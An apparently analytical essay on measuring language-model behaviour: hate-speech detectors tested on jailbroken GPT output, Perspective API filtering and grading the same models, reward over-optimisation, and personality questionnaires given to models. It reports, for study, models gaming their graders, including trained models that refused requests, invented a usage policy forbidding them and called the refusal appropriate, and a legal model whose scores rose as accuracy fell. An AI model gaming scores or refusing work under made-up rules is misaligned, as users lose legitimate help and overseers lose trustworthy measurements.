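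HateBench uses macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text. The paper also gives the share of harmless samples that Perspective classified correctly and the number of hateful and harmless samples from each model. Readers can use these figures to calculate the share of hateful samples that Perspective caught.

| Perspective on | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful samples | 1,079 | 321 |
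| Harmless samples | 422 | 726 |
| Sensitivity (worked out) | about 94% | about 98% |
| Specificity (published) | 81.5% | 46.3% |

Perspective missed almost none of GPT-4's hate speech, but it flagged more than half of GPT-4's harmless text. (The different mix of samples contributes a little to the fall in F1. With GPT-3.5's error rates and GPT-4's mix, the score would have been about 0.84.)

Among the responses that weren't refusals, human labellers judged 72 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 31 per cent of GPT-4's to be hateful. Perspective would have flagged about 72 and 67 per cent, rating the two models as nearly equal even though GPT-3.5 wrote hate speech more than twice as often.

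### Swearing without hatred

Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results on GPT-4. The first is that its text was less fluent and more varied, which might confuse a detector, though that would more naturally explain missed hate speech than false alarms. The second is profanity, which fits the false alarms better. It appeared in 53 per cent of GPT-4's harmless samples, compared with 17 per cent of GPT-3.5's. One harmless GPT-4 sample praises women's ability to multitask, with a swear word in nearly every clause, and OpenAI's detector labelled it as hate.

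The paper treats the swearing as a habit of GPT-4, but both jailbreak prompts require at least two swear words in every sentence. GPT-4 seems often to have followed that instruction while refusing to write anything hateful. GPT-3.5 got the same instruction but wrote hate speech far more often, so perhaps fewer of its answers with swearing ended up among the harmless samples. If so, the low F1 comes mostly from a combination of prompt and model that ordinary users would rarely produce.

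The weakness was already present on human text. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 18 harmless sentences with swear words, such as happy exclamations about getting a job, and Perspective rated every one as toxic. They were looking for weak points, so this result doesn't estimate how often Perspective errs in general. But swearing and hostility probably occur together in most collections of human hate speech, and a classifier can do well on those by treating swearing as a sign of hostility. The jailbreaks separated the two, much as asking for short sentences can improve a readability score without making an explanation clearer.

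OpenAI designed its moderation tool to check both the text people send to its models and the text the models produce. It had the best score of the eight detectors on GPT-3.5, but on GPT-4 its score fell by almost as much as Perspective's. The score of TweetHate, which was trained on 13 collections of human tweets, hardly changed. Shen and colleagues don't explain why. I suspect that tweets contain plenty of friendly swearing, so TweetHate's training data had already weakened the link between profanity and hate. Whatever the reason, the variety of the training text seems to have mattered more here than whether people or models had written it, as it did for the spam filters in the CyberCane experiments.

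### Worse on people than on models

All eight detectors scored lower on human comments than on the model samples as a whole. All except Perspective scored even lower on human comments than on GPT-4 samples. This doesn't fit well with the idea that human-built detectors work on human text and fail on machine text. Perspective's score of 0.621 on GPT-4 is only 0.058 below its score of 0.679 on human comments.

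The model samples were an easier test than the human comments, so the comparison does not show that models' hate speech is easier to detect in general. The human comments came from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, where people reply to posts that a detector never sees and use irony or coded terms. The model samples came from prompts that asked outright for praise or abuse of a named group, which Shen and colleagues describe as close to a best case for the detectors. Different people also labelled the two collections, so authorship is only one of the differences between them.

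A detector's performance on text about particular groups may change between human comments and model output, even when its average carries over. On human comments, Perspective had a higher F1 on text about gay people (0.804) than on text about straight people (0.757). On model samples the order reversed, with 0.667 for gay people and 0.834 for straight people. An audit of bias on human comments would have misled a developer about which group the detector would misjudge text about, whether harmless or abusive, in model output.

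Becker, Jongen and colleagues published a replication, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, in September 2026. They reran the detectors on the original samples and the human comments, and generated a new set with nine models. Their overall scores on the original samples are close to the first study's (0.819 for Perspective, against 0.821), but the scores for particular sources look quite different.

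| Perspective's F1 on | HateBench | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.878 | 0.933 |
| GPT-4 | 0.621 | 0.613 |
| OPT (Meta, 2022) | 0.715 | 0.593 |
| Human comments | 0.679 | 0.484 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the formula. The precision and recall that Becker and colleagues publish for Perspective combine to give an ordinary F1 for hateful text, without the average over both classes. The counts worked out above for GPT-3.5 give an F1 of 0.93 for hateful text alone and 0.88 for the average, which match the two papers. For GPT-4 they give 0.61 and 0.62, which match as well. (The explanation doesn't work for every model. The replication's scores for Baichuan2, a Chinese model, are too low for it.)

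The replication also finds the drop on GPT-4 and the poor results on human-written text, but the even lower scores on human text don't necessarily mean that the detectors have got worse. Perspective's error rates on GPT-3.5 give an ordinary F1 of 0.93 when 72 per cent of samples are hateful, but would give about 0.52 if only 10 per cent were. If hateful comments make up a smaller share of the human set than of the model sets, that difference explains some of the gap between human and model scores.

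### Thresholds chosen after the fact

The HateBench paper doesn't give the thresholds it used for its detectors, so Becker and colleagues had to contact its authors and reconstruct the thresholds from the released data. For their own tests, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each detector. They chose and tested these thresholds on the same samples, so their scores are somewhat too high. The thresholds would also be wrong for real chatbot traffic, where hate speech is much rarer.

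A badly chosen threshold lowers some detectors' performance more than others'. TweetHate's F1 stayed almost level across a wide range of thresholds because TweetHate scores most texts near either end of the scale. Perspective and OpenAI's newer moderation model score more texts in the middle, so their F1 rose to a peak and fell on both sides. HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain, two open-source detectors, did well only within a narrow range of thresholds.

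A threshold can also decide whether a detector appears biased. Becker and colleagues found that nearly every detector, at the thresholds they chose, wrongly flagged large amounts of harmless text about gay people, including a sentence whose writer is glad to be gay. The problem disappeared when they used the original study's results. They report 87 correct flags and 508 false ones for Perspective, but neither set of model samples contains that many texts about gay people, so the counts must include something else or be mistaken. The weakness is still believable, because Jigsaw's slides on Data Council's website show a naively trained model scoring an announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival at 0.82. Jigsaw added harmless Wikipedia text to its training data to counter the problem.

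### Models that write no hate speech

When Becker and colleagues repeated the original prompts and jailbreaks, GPT-4 produced no hateful samples, down from 321 in the first study. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, two small OpenAI models from 2025, also produced none. Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, produced 1,253, so the change reflects particular developers' safeguards more than a general trend. A language model supplied most of the labels, but the team found no disagreements when they checked 100 samples each from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS by hand.

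For a model that writes no hate speech, F1 stops being useful. It can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of hateful texts flagged, FP the number of harmless texts flagged and FN the number of hateful texts missed. With no hateful texts, TP and FN are both zero. A detector that wrongly flags one of GPT-5-nano's 315 harmless samples then has an F1 of 0, the same as a detector that flags all 315. A detector that makes no mistakes has an F1 of 0/0, which is undefined.

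Becker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that detectors perform significantly worse on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5" than on GPT-3.5. The original samples support this conclusion for GPT-4, with the qualification about swearing, but no F1 score could support it for GPT-5-nano.

Specificity is still measurable. If a detector flagged none of the 315 harmless samples, one could be 95 per cent confident that its false positive rate on such text was below about 1 per cent. The refusals, which both studies removed, are also worth scoring. They made up 1,521 of GPT-5-nano's 1,836 responses, so a user who typed these prompts would usually see one. A polite refusal to say anything harmful about Muslims names a group and uses a word associated with abuse, so a detector that reacts to such words might flag it.

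Evaluators have to measure sensitivity on hateful text from another source and assume that the newer model's rare hateful replies would look similar. Perspective's 98 per cent on GPT-4 is mildly encouraging, but most of the hateful samples in that study came from jailbreaks that also told the model to swear, which probably made them easy to catch. The same contempt in polite language would be much harder to detect.

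## When one classifier filters the training data and grades the model

Developers have used Perspective API both to build language models and to grade them, so its mistakes can shape a model before anyone measures it. An instrument is independent of what it measures if its errors on a model's output don't depend on how the developer made the model or when someone scored it. Comparisons between models depend on this independence, because a classifier whose errors differ from model to model may rank them in the wrong order. A classifier that wrongly flags 5 per cent of every model's harmless replies can still rank the models in roughly the right order.

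Independence can fail in three ways. A developer may optimise against the score, which rewards outputs the instrument wrongly passes as well as real improvement. The same instrument may supply the training labels or data and also grade the model, which makes the evaluation circular. Or the instrument may change, so that two models get different scores because people scored them with different versions.

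### Three ways to lower a toxicity score

The most informative early test is from DeepMind. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on a large collection of web pages. They tried three methods of making it less toxic:

- a training filter, which removed every page that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, leaving 85, 57 or 22 per cent of the pages;
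- an output filter, which drew up to four continuations of a prompt and kept the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or else the lowest-scoring one;
- and steering, which nudged the model's internal state away from toxic text as it wrote.

They chose a separate classifier for the output filter to avoid using Perspective for both filtering and grading. But they trained it on Civil Comments, a collection Jigsaw had released, so the two classifiers probably shared some errors.

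Perspective then graded the results on RealToxicityPrompts. These are the shares of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5:

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |

At least three people also rated each of 300 continuations per setting. Their average toxicity ratings fell too, largely in line with Perspective's scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong filtering, the raters judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. With the strictest training filter, 30.2 per cent of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

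### Why the mistakes remain

Suppose filtering changes the chatbot's output in the first section's made-up example like this:

| In 1,000 replies | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Toxic but missed | 20 | 10 |
| Harmless but flagged | 45 | 30 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 36% | 79% |
| Share of toxic replies missed | 20% | 56% |

The filter reduced the number of toxic replies from 100 to 18. But the toxic replies that the classifier detects fell much faster than its errors did. One likely reason is that a model learns insults mainly from high-scoring pages, which the filter deletes, while gay people also appear in many low-scoring pages. The model therefore still writes about them, and the classifier still misclassifies some of what it writes. Some toxic text also survives because the filter missed it.

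*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives a small real example from a system that screens text with Jev, a commercial safety classifier. The system's output reviewer, which ran after an earlier filter, blocked 13 replies, six of which were safe.

### The cost to text about minorities

Filtering also made the DeepMind model worse at predicting text about and by minority groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this with loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412). Filtering the training data raised the loss more for actresses than for actors. Among the ethnic groups they compared, the largest increase was for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The model was already worse at tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned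 English, and filtering widened the gap.

Perspective's scores were also misleading about the filtered model's behaviour. When the prompts were tweets in African-American English, 22 per cent led to at least one continuation scoring above 0.5, compared with 14 per cent for white-aligned English. Human raters found similar, very low toxicity in both sets, though they saw only 100 samples from each.

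This kind of harm can also fail to show up in the loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter that accepts at least a share ε of samples raises the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most ln(1/ε)/n, which is only 0.03 when ε = 0.05 and n = 100. A filter could therefore reject nearly every mention of actresses and leave the loss almost unchanged.

Later filters raise similar concerns. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared several ways of removing harmful text from training data, and women were the most affected group under every rule-based and classifier-based method. The *Apertus* (2025) team, which built an open multilingual model, trained its own toxicity classifiers for nine languages and deleted the highest-scoring 5 per cent of documents in each, regardless of how many were toxic. Perspective gave a score of 0.5 or more to only 0.6 per cent of the web pages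 that DeepMind used. If Apertus's pages were similar, most of the deleted documents were harmless.

### Training harder against a score

A developer can also optimise for the score directly, by generating many replies and keeping the one that scores best, or by training the model to produce high-scoring replies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies, in which the score is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature.

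| Reply | How often the model writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks useful because it prefers A to B, and C is rare. A random reply has an average quality of 0.74, and keeping the best-scoring of four replies raises the average to 0.84. But 100 replies include at least one C 87 per cent of the time, and C always scores highest, so keeping the best-scoring of 100 lowers the average to 0.47. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on whether the true goal or the score's errors have the more extreme values. If the errors do, strong selection stops helping and can become harmful.

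Recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's scores kept rising during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Similarly, a model told to hit a grade level may change its sentence lengths without explaining anything better.

Safety training with a probability score did better. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to write replies that Jev gave a low probability of being harmful. Separate LLM judges estimated how often Jev confidently passed harmful replies as safe. In the main run, this rate fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent of all replies to harmful prompts, and it fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability. Harm that Jev could recognise mostly fell faster, so Jev missed a growing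 share of the remaining harm, as in the made-up example.

Jev may have missed little harm from the start. When two people checked replies that Jev had passed but another judge had flagged, they marked only 13.3 per cent as harmful in their final labels. They often disagreed, so these replies seem to be borderline cases that people also find hard to judge.

The result was worse when Lee and colleagues replaced the probability with a yes-or-no verdict from the same classifier. The rate of harmful responses that the classifier confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Yet the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, fell from 28.7 per cent to about 16.5 per cent, so anyone who looked only at the benchmark would have approved the training.

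### When a second judge isn't independent

Using a different classifier for grading helps only if it makes different mistakes. Of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, also missed 15 of those 30. Lee and colleagues calculate that the two classifiers would have shared about three misses if their errors were independent. The same replies are probably hard for both to classify.

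A model can also learn tricks that work on several judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models with small LLM judges, then graded them with the larger judge that had supplied the small judges' training labels. When the small judges scored replies immediately, the models' scores from those judges rose, but their scores from the larger judge fell.

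With judges that reasoned before scoring, the larger judge's scores rose too. But the trained models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't involved in the training. On creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred one small model's replies to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 per cent of the time.

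### The filter-and-grade loop

Perspective was involved at several stages of making and testing language models. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop:

1. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label toxicity data sets and to train methods for controlling what models write.
2. Developers, including Google and DeepMind, removed text that it flagged from their training data.
3. Researchers graded the resulting models with Perspective, or with benchmarks that it had labelled.

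Park and Rudzicz (2022) ran most of this loop in a single experiment in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*. They used Perspective to rank web documents by toxicity and trained separate versions of GPT-2 on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They then generated text with a model trained on low-scoring documents, lowering the probability of words that a model trained on high-scoring documents rated as more likely.

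Park and Rudzicz tested the method on 1,225 prompts that earlier researchers had selected using Perspective scores, and Perspective also graded the continuations. The share it rated toxic fell from 38.9 per cent for ordinary GPT-2 to 5.75 per cent with the method. Nobody rated the text by hand. The DeepMind ratings make a real improvement plausible, but their experiment can't show how large it was.

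Errors that the filter and the grader share don't appear in the result:

| Perspective's error | What the filter does | What the grade shows |
|---|---|---|
| Flags harmless text about gay people | Deletes it, so the model learns to write less of it | Fewer flags, which looks like an improvement |
| Misses contempt in polite language | Leaves it for the model to learn from | Low toxicity, whatever the model has learned |

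The share of replies that a classifier flags is

flagged = s × b + f × (1 − b),

where s, b and f are the sensitivity, base rate and false positive rate, as for the spam filters. Before filtering, the made-up classifier flags 12.5 per cent of replies (s = 0.8, b = 10 per cent, f = 0.05). If the model then replaces open insults with polite contempt, s might fall to 0.3 while b stays the same. The classifier would flag 7.5 per cent, and the model would appear 40 per cent less toxic while writing just as many toxic replies. Separating a fall in s from a fall in b requires labels from another source.

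Hartmann and colleagues support their account of the loop with a literature review and didn't measure how much the loop distorted any model's grade. They show that the results can't reveal shared errors, but the size of those errors is unknown. Replacing Perspective in only one part of the loop might not help much, since *What Are They Filtering Out?* found a 77 per cent overlap between the text Perspective removed and the text another classifier removed.

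LLM judges can create the same loop. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini cleaned the training data and also graded the trained models. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 200 replies, 100 it had called safe and 100 it had called unsafe. The judge and the human labels agreed on 93 per cent of the replies, but 13 of the 14 disagreements were harmful replies that the judge had called safe.

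The paper describes the resulting harm rates as mild underestimates, but the error could be larger, because 13 of the 100 replies that the judge called safe were harmful. If those 100 were typical, a model with a reported harm rate of 10 per cent would have a true rate of about 22 per cent. The paper also argues that the bias makes its improvements look smaller than they are. That argument assumes that the judge misses about the same share of harm from every model, which may not hold when the judge has also filtered the training data.

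Another check supported the use of related judges. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), LLM judges supplied both the training reward and the final scores. Three researchers rated 150 replies without knowing the judge's scores or which model wrote each reply. The judge's ranking agreed with theirs about as well as their rankings agreed with one another (average correlations of 0.83 and 0.82). The judge tended to rate some kinds of reply as less harmful than people did, so the researchers used its scores to track changes during training but not to measure absolute levels of harm.

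### Scores from different years

The owner of an instrument can change it even if nobody trains against it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the 2020 RealToxicityPrompts data in February 2023. The first section mentioned a 49 per cent fall in toxic prompts, but their published counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46 per cent.

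Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one beginning "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Some prompts with unusual or misspelt obscenities went from low scores to high ones. Jigsaw's retraining probably made the scores more valid, but new scores could no longer be compared with old ones.

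They also rescored the saved outputs of the 37 models in HELM, the benchmark suite described in the previous section. HELM had been running for less than six months. Scores on its main toxicity measure changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes of rank because each model's rank depends on the others' scores. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is least toxic. The rescoring barely affected the least toxic models or those that HELM had added recently.

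Many studies made the problem worse by scoring new continuations with the current version of the classifier while keeping the 2020 labels for the prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both, measured toxicity was higher than when they rescored only the continuations, especially for toxic prompts. The prompts that still counted as toxic were presumably the more clearly offensive ones. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the date of scoring, and benchmark owners to rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model.

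A new version doesn't have to cause this much disruption. When Jev's version changed, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 replies for 14 cents. The verdicts matched on at least 98.2 per cent of the replies in each data set, and the number of harmful replies that Jev confidently missed went from 30 to 29. They could make this comparison because Jev has version numbers and they had kept a fixed set of replies to rescore.

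### What remains after Perspective closes

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and says Jigsaw won't directly help with migration.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 77 data sets and benchmarks, including RealToxicityPrompts. They submitted 6,162,826 records between May and August 2026 and received scores for 5,897,618. Most failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each record has six scores, an identifier and the time of the query. The archive omits the texts, so users have to get them from the original data sets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

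Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but they won't be able to score a new model's replies or test whether changing one word in a sentence changes its score. They also can't recover the versions of Perspective used in older papers. Even the archived scores have no version number, because Perspective never provided one. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language, the instructions to annotators and the remaining score distributions.

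They also propose ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version, and a record of the model, data and metric behind each result |
| Validity | A stated construct, with the conditions under which the measure applies |
| Contextuality | Scoring that can use the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
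| Multilinguality | Separate validation for each language |
| Independence | Open-source software that no company controls, and no instrument that both labels training data and grades the resulting models |
| Transparency | Open model weights, training data and annotation instructions |
| Legitimacy | A definition made with affected communities, with their disagreements kept on record |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with published findings and fixes |
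| Sustainability | Funding that survives the loss of any one funder |

Seven of these requirements would suit any instrument. Uncertainty and legitimacy matter when people disagree about the construct, and contextuality is specific to abusive language. Hartmann and colleagues found no existing classifier that meets both of the first two requirements. For example, OpenAI's moderation service uses a "latest" label, and the model it refers to may change.

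Some of the requirements conflict in practice. Scoring with context requires collecting more personal data about speakers and targets. Publishing a classifier's weights lets outsiders reproduce its scores, but it also lets any developer train against it. Under the independence requirement, the same classifier can't be used both to filter the training data and to grade the model, but this can't be enforced through open software, so evaluators would still need fresh human labels.

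### The case for a shared yardstick

Hartmann and colleagues caution that their criticism may be weak evidence of how Perspective compares with its rivals. Jigsaw published documentation, training data and bias tests for Perspective, so outsiders could find many of its faults. Closed competitors may have just as many faults that outsiders cannot document.

A shared measure is also valuable even when imperfect. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* cites an estimate that, before HELM, developers had tested models on only 17.9 per cent of its core scenarios on average, and some models had no scenario in common. If every laboratory had used its own toxicity measure, readers could not have told whether one model was less toxic than another or had been scored by a more lenient classifier. Perspective gave them a common scale, and the DeepMind ratings suggest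 that large differences in Perspective scores usually reflected differences that people would notice.

That defence works best when the classifier makes similar errors on every model in the comparison and everyone scores with the same version. If one developer has filtered its training data with Perspective and another hasn't, human raters need to confirm any small difference between their models' scores.

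## Psychological questionnaires: what they assume about the respondent

A toxicity classifier scores text that a model wrote for some other purpose, but a psychological questionnaire asks the model to describe itself. The score is meaningful only if the respondent understands each statement, compares it with something fairly stable about itself, and gives an answer that depends on what the statement says. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how far people fall short of these conditions. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) argues that the usual scales for dark personality traits rely on introspection, stable internal states and consistent answering, and that language models don't meet these requirements.

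The last condition is the easiest to test because doing so requires no theory of what happens inside a model. A respondent who agrees with "I worry about things" should tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". If it agrees with both, its answers depend on something other than what the items say.

### How psychologists build an inventory

People who design personality inventories start with a theory of what they want to measure. The best-known theory, the Big Five, describes people by their openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, the designers write short statements, called items. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things", raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", lowers it.

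They then give the items to a large sample from the target population and run a factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If the theory is right, the neuroticism items form one group and the extraversion items another. An item's loading measures how closely its answers follow a trait. The makers drop or rewrite items that load on the wrong trait, collect new answers and repeat the analysis. They usually check the final selection on respondents they had held back.

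On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the scorer subtracts each answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6, so that a high number always indicates more of the trait. The scorer then averages the items.

Factor analysis works only because people differ. It can find a neuroticism factor because some people in the sample worry more than others, and this affects their answers to a whole set of items. A model may give the same answers every time, and even when its answers vary, the variation may have nothing to do with worrying.

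### Personality scores as safety evidence

Developers have reason to want personality profiles of their models because they deliberately shape the models' character. So do researchers who use models as stand-ins for human participants. Safety is another reason. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) suggested that personality tests could identify toxic behaviour before a model's release. Researchers have therefore given models scales for the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. They have also used risk-preference tests, which ask how willing a respondent is to take risks or offer a choice between gambles.

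Researchers still give psychological questionnaires to language models. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 inventories in Russian to 22 models, including GPT-5.5. They included dark-trait scales to look for unsafe or adversarial responses. Nearly all the models scored high on neuroticism, and Qwen3 scored highest on aggression and Machiavellianism. The team warns that these terms are metaphors when applied to a model, but someone choosing a model may well take the scores literally.

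One study shows how such a score can mislead. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two questionnaires to 365 British adults and about 400 times to each of three GPT models that are now obsolete. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, which on its own would suggest an unsafe model. But when GPT-3.5 scored higher on these traits, it also tended to score higher on honesty and humility, with correlations of about 0.4. In people, the correlations were −0.33 and −0.37.

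The GPT models' answers to the dark-trait items had too little in common to justify a factor analysis. On the other questionnaire, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever trait they were meant to measure. The answers seemed to depend more on which way an item was worded than on what it was about.

### Equal loadings and equal intercepts

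Measurement invariance makes the requirement for comparing groups exact. For a single item, write

X = α + λξ + ε,

where X is the answer, ξ is the respondent's level of the trait, λ is the loading, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. The intercept α is the expected answer from a respondent whose trait level is zero, which by convention usually means average. An item is invariant if respondents with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers in every group g:

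F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ).

Psychologists test this requirement in steps. If the loadings are equal, a one-unit rise in the trait changes the answer by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether extraversion goes with risk-taking as strongly in models as in people, but they can't yet compare averages. Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8 in both groups, but an intercept of 3 for people and 4 for models. A person and a model who both have an average level of the trait would answer 3 and 4. Scoring both answers with the human values would put the model 1.25 units higher on the trait (1 divided by 0.8), although the two have the same amount.

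Equal intercepts rule out that mistake, so a claim that a model is more neurotic than the average person requires both conditions to hold between the model and people. Ranking models requires both to hold across the models being ranked. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody can assume this, because developers train models on such different data.

They also give an example in which even the loadings differ. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness in a human sample, so the trait explained about 36 per cent of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6 per cent.

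Some researchers think full invariance is too strict a requirement for comparing groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in models, cites evidence that a widely used index of human values does not meet it across countries. The index's creator rejects the requirement. That objection is reasonable when differences in loadings or intercepts are small. It is much weaker when a model agrees with opposite statements, because then the score isn't even a rough guide to the trait.

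### Separating the trait from the bias

The most thorough test of what drives models' answers comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They describe respondent i's answer to item j as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and ε is noise. The response bias b shifts every answer in the same direction regardless of the item's content, towards agreeing if b is positive and towards disagreeing if it is negative.

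Let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any reversing. Apart from noise, F equals θ + b and R equals 2m − θ + b. Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m.

Take a made-up model and a made-up person who answer neuroticism items on a scale from 1 to 5, so that m is 3.

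| | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, forward-keyed items | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Average answer, reverse-keyed items | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Trait | 3.1 | 4.15 |
| Bias | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Score from forward-keyed items only | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Score from reverse-keyed items only | 2.0 | 4.1 |

A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give both the person and the model a score of 4.2, which means very neurotic. That is about right for the person. But the model agrees nearly as strongly that it keeps its cool as that it worries, so its trait estimate is almost exactly in the middle. On a questionnaire with only reverse-keyed items, the same model would have scored as unusually calm.

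Most questionnaires fall somewhere between these extremes. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the expected score is

score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b.

The bias disappears only when half of the items are reverse-scored. In the Short Dark Triad, one of the scales that Fedorinina and colleagues used, only five of the 27 items are, according to *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026). Its total score therefore keeps about 63 per cent of the bias. A model with a trait of 3.1 and a bias of 1.1 would score about 3.8, while a model with the same trait and a bias of −1.1 would score about 2.4. A safety team that relied on the total would worry about the first model and approve the second, although they differ only in their tendency to agree or disagree.

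A tendency to agree with questionnaire items may affect some well-known results. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, reports that early models such as GPT-3 often had high dark-triad scores, and attributes them to unfiltered training text. Agreeing with the items would have raised the same scores.

### Results from 56 models

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok models. They used 29 instruments, counting each scale or task for a single trait separately. Five came from a 300-item Big Five inventory that 20,993 people had already completed. The other 24 came from a set of risk-preference questionnaires and tasks that 1,507 people had taken in a laboratory. In the main condition, the models received each item in a new conversation, with no record of earlier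 answers.

The correlation between F and R across respondents indicates whether they differ mainly in the trait or in bias. If they differ mainly in the trait, respondents with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages rise and fall together, and the correlation is positive.

| Correlation between F and R | 56 models | 20,993 people |
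|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

For every trait, the correlation is positive for the models and negative for people. Under the response equation, a correlation of ρ means that bias accounts for a share of (1 + ρ) / 2 of the systematic differences between respondents. That share is 81 to 90 per cent for the models and 9 to 16 per cent for people. These percentages are calculated from the correlations, so they aren't additional evidence.

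Five of the open models gave the same number for every item. Excluding them lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, which still puts the share due to bias at roughly 78 to 87 per cent. Removing the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation hardly changed the result, so trouble with words like "not" doesn't explain it.

The percentages describe differences between models, not the accuracy of any one model's score. If every model had the same true level of neuroticism, nearly all the differences between them would be bias, even if each had answered sensibly. But the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint on all five traits. This pattern would appear if the models mostly ignored the content of the questions. It would also appear if they had middling personalities, though it would be odd for so many different models to be middling on every trait.

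A middling score can also be mistaken for a human one. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model that answers 4 to every item on a balanced scale scores 3, and in one reference sample the human averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. "Human-like" average scores are therefore very weak evidence that models have human-like traits.

Some models are biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would bias them all towards agreement, so it can't be the whole explanation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some current models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Meyer and colleagues don't know what causes the bias.

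### Larger models and proprietary models

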